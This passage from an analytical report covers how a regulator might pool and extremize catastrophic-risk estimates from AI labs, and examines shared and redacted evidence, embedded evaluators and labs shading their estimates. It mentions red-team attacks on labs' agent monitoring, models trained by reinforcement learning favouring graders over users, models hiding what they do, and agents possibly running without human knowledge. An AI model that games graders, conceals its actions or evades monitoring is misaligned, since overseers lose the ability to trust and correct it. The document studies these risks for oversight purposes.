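| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 65% | 1.8% |

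The values in the second column are also extremizing factors. If three labs start from the same prior and each sees one of the reports, their average reflects one report's worth of evidence, so the right factor d for extremizing away from the prior is 3.0, 1.7, 1.3 or 1.0. The Gaussian formula for γ gives slightly higher values at the two middle levels, 1.9 and 1.4.

When two of the three reports say "true" and one says "false", together they provide exactly as much evidence for "true" as a single report, at every level of dependence below 1. If three labs each saw one of these reports, their average would reflect only a third of that evidence, so the right factor is 3 even if the dependence is high. This fits Neyman's suspicion that one should extremize less when forecasts are close together. Reports that agree may all repeat the same mistake, but if they disagree, at least some of their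 errors are separate.

Shao and colleagues then gave the six reports to language models, along with the figures needed to work out the exact answer. They tested each model with and without an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got almost every answer exactly right without the instruction. When given the instruction, they followed it and discarded useful evidence, which raised their expected Brier score by 0.044, about a third of the 0.133 expected even with perfect reasoning.

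Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give agreeing reports too much weight. The instruction to count each source once made its answers worse by 0.030 when the errors were independent and better by 0.030 when the reports were copies. GPT-6 Luna improved by 0.014 with independent errors, because its answers without the instruction had stayed too close to the prior. The value of counting each source once therefore depends on how dependent the reports are and on how the person or model would otherwise have combined them.

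A regulator would rarely know the dependence as a number. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues described it only in words, such as a lower or higher level, and withheld the underlying figures. Opus 5.5 then matched the exact answer in 32% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 44%, whereas both matched it in every case when given the figures. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the exact answer depends on the withheld figures.

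Repeated safety evaluations probably provide partly independent evidence. Suppose three labs run the same public sabotage test on one model and all three get a warning. They share any flaw in the test's design, but each lab draws its own sample of the model's behaviour and may set the test up differently. With a prior of 1%, the reliability in this experiment and a dependence of 0.3, the correct risk estimate is 2.8%. Treating the three warnings as one would understate the risk at 1.8%, and treating them as independent would overstate it at 6.1%.

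### Using these results for lab estimates

None of the fitted factors can be applied directly to catastrophe estimates. The best factors ranged from about 1 for superforecaster teams to 1.55 on Metaculus and 3.4 for the tournament's large crowds, so a factor that works for one pool can be badly wrong for another. The events in these tests were also common, with about 19% happening in the superforecaster data, 20% in the larger tournament sample and 36% on Metaculus.

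Fitting an extremizing factor to the labs' own record would not work either, even if the record were fairly long. Suppose the labs' average estimate had been 5% before each of 50 earlier steps. If none had ended in catastrophe, the best-scoring factor for moving estimates away from 50% would be infinite, because every push towards zero would improve the score. After one catastrophe the best factor would be 1.32, and after three it would be 0.93, which means anti-extremizing. Even if 5% had been exactly right every time, there would be an 8% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 50 steps. And if a catastrophe were so bad that nobody could continue afterwards, the regulator could never consult a record that included one.

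The Brier score is a squared error, so it barely penalizes large relative errors on small risks. The regret that robust rules minimize has the same weakness. Reporting 0.1% when the right probability is 4.8% adds only 0.002 to the expected Brier score, which is less than the gain from extremizing in either the superforecaster data or the Metaculus test.

The regulator could instead ask the labs hundreds of routine questions and fit an extremizing factor to the answers. This would show whether the labs are underconfident on such questions, but the regulator could easily miss a wrong baseline. Extremizing an average of 5% by a factor of 1.73 gives 0.6% if the baseline is 50%, and 0.9% if it is the Metaculus base rate of 36%. Because both baselines lower the estimate, routine questions might never reveal that the choice between them matters. For a catastrophe with a prior of 1%, using that prior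 as the baseline would raise the same 5% average to 15%.

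## What AI labs share and what they keep to themselves

A lab's answers to routine questions can show how well it forecasts in general, but not how much it knows about catastrophic risk that its rivals don't. The public record gives some evidence of this, through what the labs publish, what they exchange and what they make outside evaluators leave out. Before using this record, the regulator has to decide which event the labs are estimating.

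### Four models or one question

If a forecaster asks each of four labs for the chance that its own planned step ends in catastrophe, the answers are probabilities of four different events, and pooling them makes no sense. Suppose the answers are 2%, 5%, 5% and 10%. The chance that at least one of the steps ends in catastrophe is about 20% if the risks are independent, and 10% if they overlap as much as they can. Averaging the log-odds gives 4.8%, and extremizing lowers that estimate, moving it further from both figures.

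Risk estimates from different labs can be pooled only if they address the same question, such as whether models trained with current methods would undermine their overseers if they ran their own training experiments. A lab's private evidence justifies extremizing the pooled estimate only to the extent that it is relevant to that question, and much of it is mainly about the lab's own model.

In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found evidence that applies mainly to one lab. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR says this exposed several new vulnerabilities. They raise the risk at Anthropic until the company fixes them, but they are weak evidence about the monitoring at Google or Meta.

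Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. As this training goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for. Other labs also use reinforcement learning, so the finding is relevant to their models too. While only OpenAI and Apollo knew about it, it was private evidence about the common question.

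Many findings fall in between, and how much a finding about one lab's model should change estimates for other labs' models depends on what caused it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training method all the labs use tends to produce models that hide what they are doing. If it does, half of the models trained with it hide things. If it doesn't, 5% still do by accident. A lab that catches its own model hiding things should raise the 10% to 53%. But if 40% of models would do it by accident, the same discovery should raise the 10% only to 12%, even though it is equally bad news about the lab's own model.

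### Levels instead of percentages

The extremizing formula takes percentages, but the labs' risk reports mostly state their conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from models automating research and development as "very low". In its August 2026 report it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

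The August report comes close to calculating the expected harm from misalignment. It splits that harm into several terms and writes each as a product of factors. But its arguments give the factors levels such as "low" and "somewhat low" rather than numbers, so the factors can't be multiplied.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that "High" in the company's Preparedness Framework describes a model's capability in areas such as biology or hacking. So one company could rate a model's capability as high and another could rate the risk from the same model as low without disagreeing about anything.

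When a regulator converts a lab's verbal risk rating into a percentage herself, she adds an error that extremizing then enlarges. If she reads "low" as 1% when the labs mean 0.1%, her odds are about ten times too high. Extremizing with d = 1.5 makes them about 32 times too high, whichever baseline she uses. It is better to ask every lab for a percentage on the same precisely worded question.

Verbal ratings also obscure what an agreement is based on. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's "very low" rating from February and found that the published evidence didn't adequately support it. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the rating, because its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do the research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported that it could. So the two organisations gave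 the same rating based on partly different evidence. A regulator can't work out from two "very low" ratings how much extra confidence that justifies, as she could have from two percentages and a baseline.

### What every lab already knows

The labs can all read the published research, including the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They also publish their own safety policies. METR has collected the policies of eight companies, and in December 2025 it described the components these policies have in common. The labs therefore share some ideas about which dangers to look for, as well as evidence about those dangers.

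The labs also share outside testers. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers. For GPT-5, OpenAI used METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete and a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio. Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio. METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and did the same for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

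Running one test on two models produces two results, so a regulator shouldn't treat them as a single piece of evidence. But both results are subject to the test's weaknesses. If METR's tasks don't detect some dangerous ability, every lab that relies on them will miss it, and the labs' agreement will look like confirmation.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. According to VentureBeat, one finding was that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude. Anthropic said it took part because "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone." The companies tested released models and published the results, so the exchange mainly added to public evidence. Each company also learned which situations the other considered worth testing, and that knowledge affects later private tests.

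Exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, are less visible. Its member companies agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An outside panel would miss any evidence they share this way.

### One evaluator inside two companies

Since autumn 2026, METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

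A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length and concludes that they fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than he promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

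Confidentiality rules are meant to stop an evaluator that works with two labs from carrying evidence from one to the other, which would increase the overlap. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 forbid assessors to disclose its confidential information or to use it for anything except their work for OpenAI. METR (2026) describes similar barriers inside its own organisation. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. METR also warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to.

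Methods pass between labs more easily than findings. METR makes its test tasks and methodology widely available to its own staff and publishes much of this work. Seven months after the report on Anthropic's monitoring, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR staff member and a researcher from Redwood Research also found new vulnerabilities. Neither company had to learn the details of the other's weaknesses for this to happen. But once both results were public, every lab had some evidence that internal monitoring tends to have vulnerabilities, which is much more relevant to the common question than either company's vulnerabilities alone.

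Embedded evaluators probably increase the overlap between labs only a little, mainly through what they publish. Their larger effect is to give one organisation a view of several labs. METR had already tried this on a bigger scale for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one on whether AI agents inside the four companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they couldn't make such an operation highly robust.

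An evaluator in this position resembles the oracular aggregator of the Gaussian model, who can inspect everyone's evidence and count each piece once. If METR gave a probability on that basis, the regulator shouldn't extremize it or add it to the pool as a fifth forecast. In the example where four labs report about 5%, an evaluator who had seen all the evidence would give the right answer, 7.6%. Pooling all five reports and pushing the result away from the common-evidence baseline of 4.3% with d = 5 gives 13%, because that counts each lab's private evidence twice, in the lab's own report and in the evaluator's.

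In practice, METR's view is less complete than this. Its internal barriers may have kept any one person there from seeing the evidence from both companies. Any of the four companies in the pilot could have withdrawn without METR announcing it. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a reader can't tell which of them had unusual evidence. And when only one evaluator reads the evidence, there are no other readings to offset its errors.

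Asking METR whether the labs' private findings repeat one another might help the regulator more than getting another probability. She can't learn this from the four percentages, and METR could answer without describing any of the findings, if the companies agreed.

### What the labs hold back

The best evidence about what the labs keep private also comes from METR. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had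 between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Other private evidence concerns models the public has never used. Anthropic's August report covered an internal model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the company's strongest named model at the time. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model at OpenAI, but its agreement doesn't allow it to publish results about such models. Only the OpenAI board's safety committee will get Transluce's full findings.

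Labs also learn from watching their own staff use AI. METR notes that Anthropic's February report drew on internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, none of which outsiders could inspect in full. Training details are even less accessible. Anthropic says it can't publicly share commercially sensitive information, such as compute and training details. Some evidence exists only in conversations, and Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

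A lab may not have used all the evidence about its own models. When Anthropic published its August report, it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security Institute. Extremizing can't recover evidence that no lab has taken into account, because it only gives extra weight to evidence that is already in somebody's estimate.

### Secrets that expire

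Private evidence can become shared evidence within months. Suppose a lab's model does something unintended on a real website in July, and the lab notices in August and publishes an account in October. Until August, no one's risk estimate accounts for the incident. From August to October it is the lab's private evidence, and after that every lab can use it. A regulator who collected one lab's estimate in September and another's in November would be pooling forecasts made when the labs shared different amounts of evidence.

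A conclusion can also become public while the evidence for it stays secret, as happened with METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. In the four-lab example, the first lab had private results that added 0.4 to its log-odds. Suppose an evaluator publishes what those results imply without the details, and the other three labs believe it. Each then adds 0.4 too, which raises the labs' average from 5.0% to 6.6%. The right answer is still 7.6%, because no new evidence has appeared.

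If the regulator keeps using the old baseline of 4.3% with d = 4, she gets about 21%, because she counts the first lab's results four times. She has to raise the baseline to 6.3%, which includes the published conclusion, and then d = 4 gives 7.6% again. She can make this correction without seeing the redacted evidence, but she has to notice that the labs have all read the evaluator's conclusion.

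Contracts can also set an end date for confidentiality. In one of the excerpts OpenAI published, the duty lapses two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. By then the evidence may concern models that nobody uses any more.

### What silence may indicate

The regulator can't assume that the withheld evidence resembles the published evidence. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." This was accurate, but it left out how close Anthropic's estimate was to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public statement with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of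 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

How much an unpublished result should change a risk estimate depends on why the lab withheld it. Suppose a safety test gives an alarming result for half of all dangerous models and a tenth of safe ones. An alarming result would raise a risk estimate of 1% to 4.8%. If a lab publishes every reassuring result but withholds half of the alarming ones, its silence also raises the estimate to 4.8%, because it withholds only alarming results. If it withholds half of all its results to protect trade secrets, its silence leaves the estimate at 1%. If it withholds half of the alarming results and a tenth of the reassuring ones, silence should raise the estimate to 2.1%.

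Labs have some reasons to withhold evidence whether it is alarming or reassuring, and other reasons to withhold unflattering evidence in particular. Anthropic says it redacts material that could help competitors or malicious actors, which could include either alarming or reassuring results. Apollo's agreement doesn't let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But METR acknowledges that in its report on four companies it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. The published record therefore probably looks somewhat more reassuring than the full one, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

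The table sorts the main kinds of evidence by what they would add to a pooled estimate. Evidence gives a reason to extremize only if it bears on the common question and is missing from some of the labs' estimates.

| Evidence | Who has it | Does it bear on the common question? | Is it in each lab's estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Everyone | Yes | Yes, mostly |
| Scores of released models on common tests | Everyone | Partly | Yes, mostly |
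| Information exchanged within the industry | Participating labs | Partly | In the participants' estimates |
| An evaluator's published conclusions | Everyone | Often | Only in estimates made after publication |
| Evidence the evaluator had to redact | One lab and the evaluator | Often | Only in that lab's |
| Tests of unreleased models | One lab, sometimes an evaluator | Yes, if rivals are building similar models | Only in that lab's |
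| Training details | One lab | Yes, if rivals use similar methods | Only in that lab's |
| Holes in a lab's own monitoring | One lab, sometimes an evaluator | Slightly | Only in that lab's |
| Incidents a lab has noticed but not disclosed | One lab | Sometimes | Only in that lab's |
| Behaviour of systems that don't exist yet | Nobody | Yes | No |

### Why hidden evidence could justify a push

The labs keep important evidence secret. METR spent eleven weeks inside one company, which wouldn't let it publish most of the evidence that had persuaded it. If the other labs hold similar material, their estimates depend on a lot of evidence that their rivals haven't seen.

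Anthropic's reason for the redactions strengthens this argument. A result can only accelerate other developers if it also holds for their models, so commercial secrecy tends to hide the findings that carry over to other labs and leaves labs freer to publish the rest. Not every trade secret is relevant to catastrophic risk. From a cheaper way to train a model, a forecaster might learn about the pace of progress but nothing about whether the model will obey. Still, the pace of progress is a large part of the question when the planned step is to let a model run training experiments.

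A lab that sees its research speeding up, or catches its model hiding something, also can't tell on its own whether this is a general pattern or a local accident. In the earlier example, one lab that caught its model hiding things put the chance of a general problem at 53%. If two labs each found this independently and didn't tell each other, both would report 53%, but the right pooled answer would be 92%. Extremizing the 53% away from the 10% prior with d = 2 gives this answer. Extremizing it away from 50% by the same factor gives only 55%.

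### Why it may justify very little

Private evidence may leave even the people who have it uncertain. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about how to combine it. METR estimated a twofold acceleration but warned that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. When it included models from all developers in the main benchmark analysis, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

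Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far it applies to more complicated work. The question of catastrophe goes much further beyond the data, because it depends on how more capable future models will behave, whether they will hide their intentions, and whether people could still correct them. No lab has tested these models, since they don't exist yet. For its August report, Anthropic tried to list every route by which misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with eight. Its case that the list is long enough rests largely on having looked carefully and found no others, and any rival could make the same argument without access to Anthropic's data.

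METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read the private version of Anthropic's report, so the disagreement came from differences in judgement rather than information.

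How much the regulator should extremize depends on how much of the labs' differences comes from private evidence and how much from judgement. Suppose she has a good common-evidence baseline of 4.3%, and the four labs again average 5.0%. Each lab's distance from the baseline is the sum of its private evidence and its error in reading the shared evidence. If these two parts are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the best extremizing factor is the number of labs multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from private evidence.

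| Share from private evidence | Best factor from 4.3% | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 | 7.6% |
| Half | 2 | 5.8% |
| A quarter | 1 | 5.0% |
| A tenth | 0.4 | 4.6% |

With four labs, extremizing the average away from the common-evidence baseline makes sense only if private evidence accounts for more than a quarter of the variance. Below that share, the average is already too far from the baseline. A share above a quarter seems quite possible for the pace of progress, where the labs redact evidence. It seems unlikely for how future systems will behave, because the labs' differences there must come almost entirely from theory. A regulator could ask for separate estimates on the two subjects and extremize only the first, which would be better than choosing one extremizing factor for a probability that mixes them.

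### When every lab leans the same way

The labs have a financial interest in low risk estimates. A high estimate could delay a product or lead to regulation, so all of them might report somewhat less risk than they believe. The gap between the public and private wording of Anthropic's August report is consistent with this, as is the missing survey answer that it counted as a "no", although that may have been a mistake. But Anthropic also raised one of its risk ratings in August, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September. Some labs may understate risk much less than others, or not at all.

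If the labs do all shade their estimates, extremizing from a fixed baseline enlarges the bias. Suppose the four labs in the example halve their odds, so that their average falls from 5.0% to 2.6%, when the right answer is 7.6%. Extremizing the unshaded average away from 50% with d = 1.5 already moves it in the wrong direction, to 1.2%, which is much too low. Extremizing the shaded average gives 0.42%, about one eighteenth of the right answer, because the odds are now nearly three times smaller again.

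A better baseline corrects the direction of the adjustment, but labs can still shade their reports. With an outside panel's baseline of 4.3% and d = 4, the shaded reports give a pooled estimate of 0.5%, because the formula treats the halving of the odds as four separate pieces of reassuring evidence. If the labs expect one another to shade and honestly predict the shaded reports, a baseline from those predictions moves down with the reports, and the pooled estimate is 4.0%. That is still too low, but only by the factor of two in the odds that the shading introduced.
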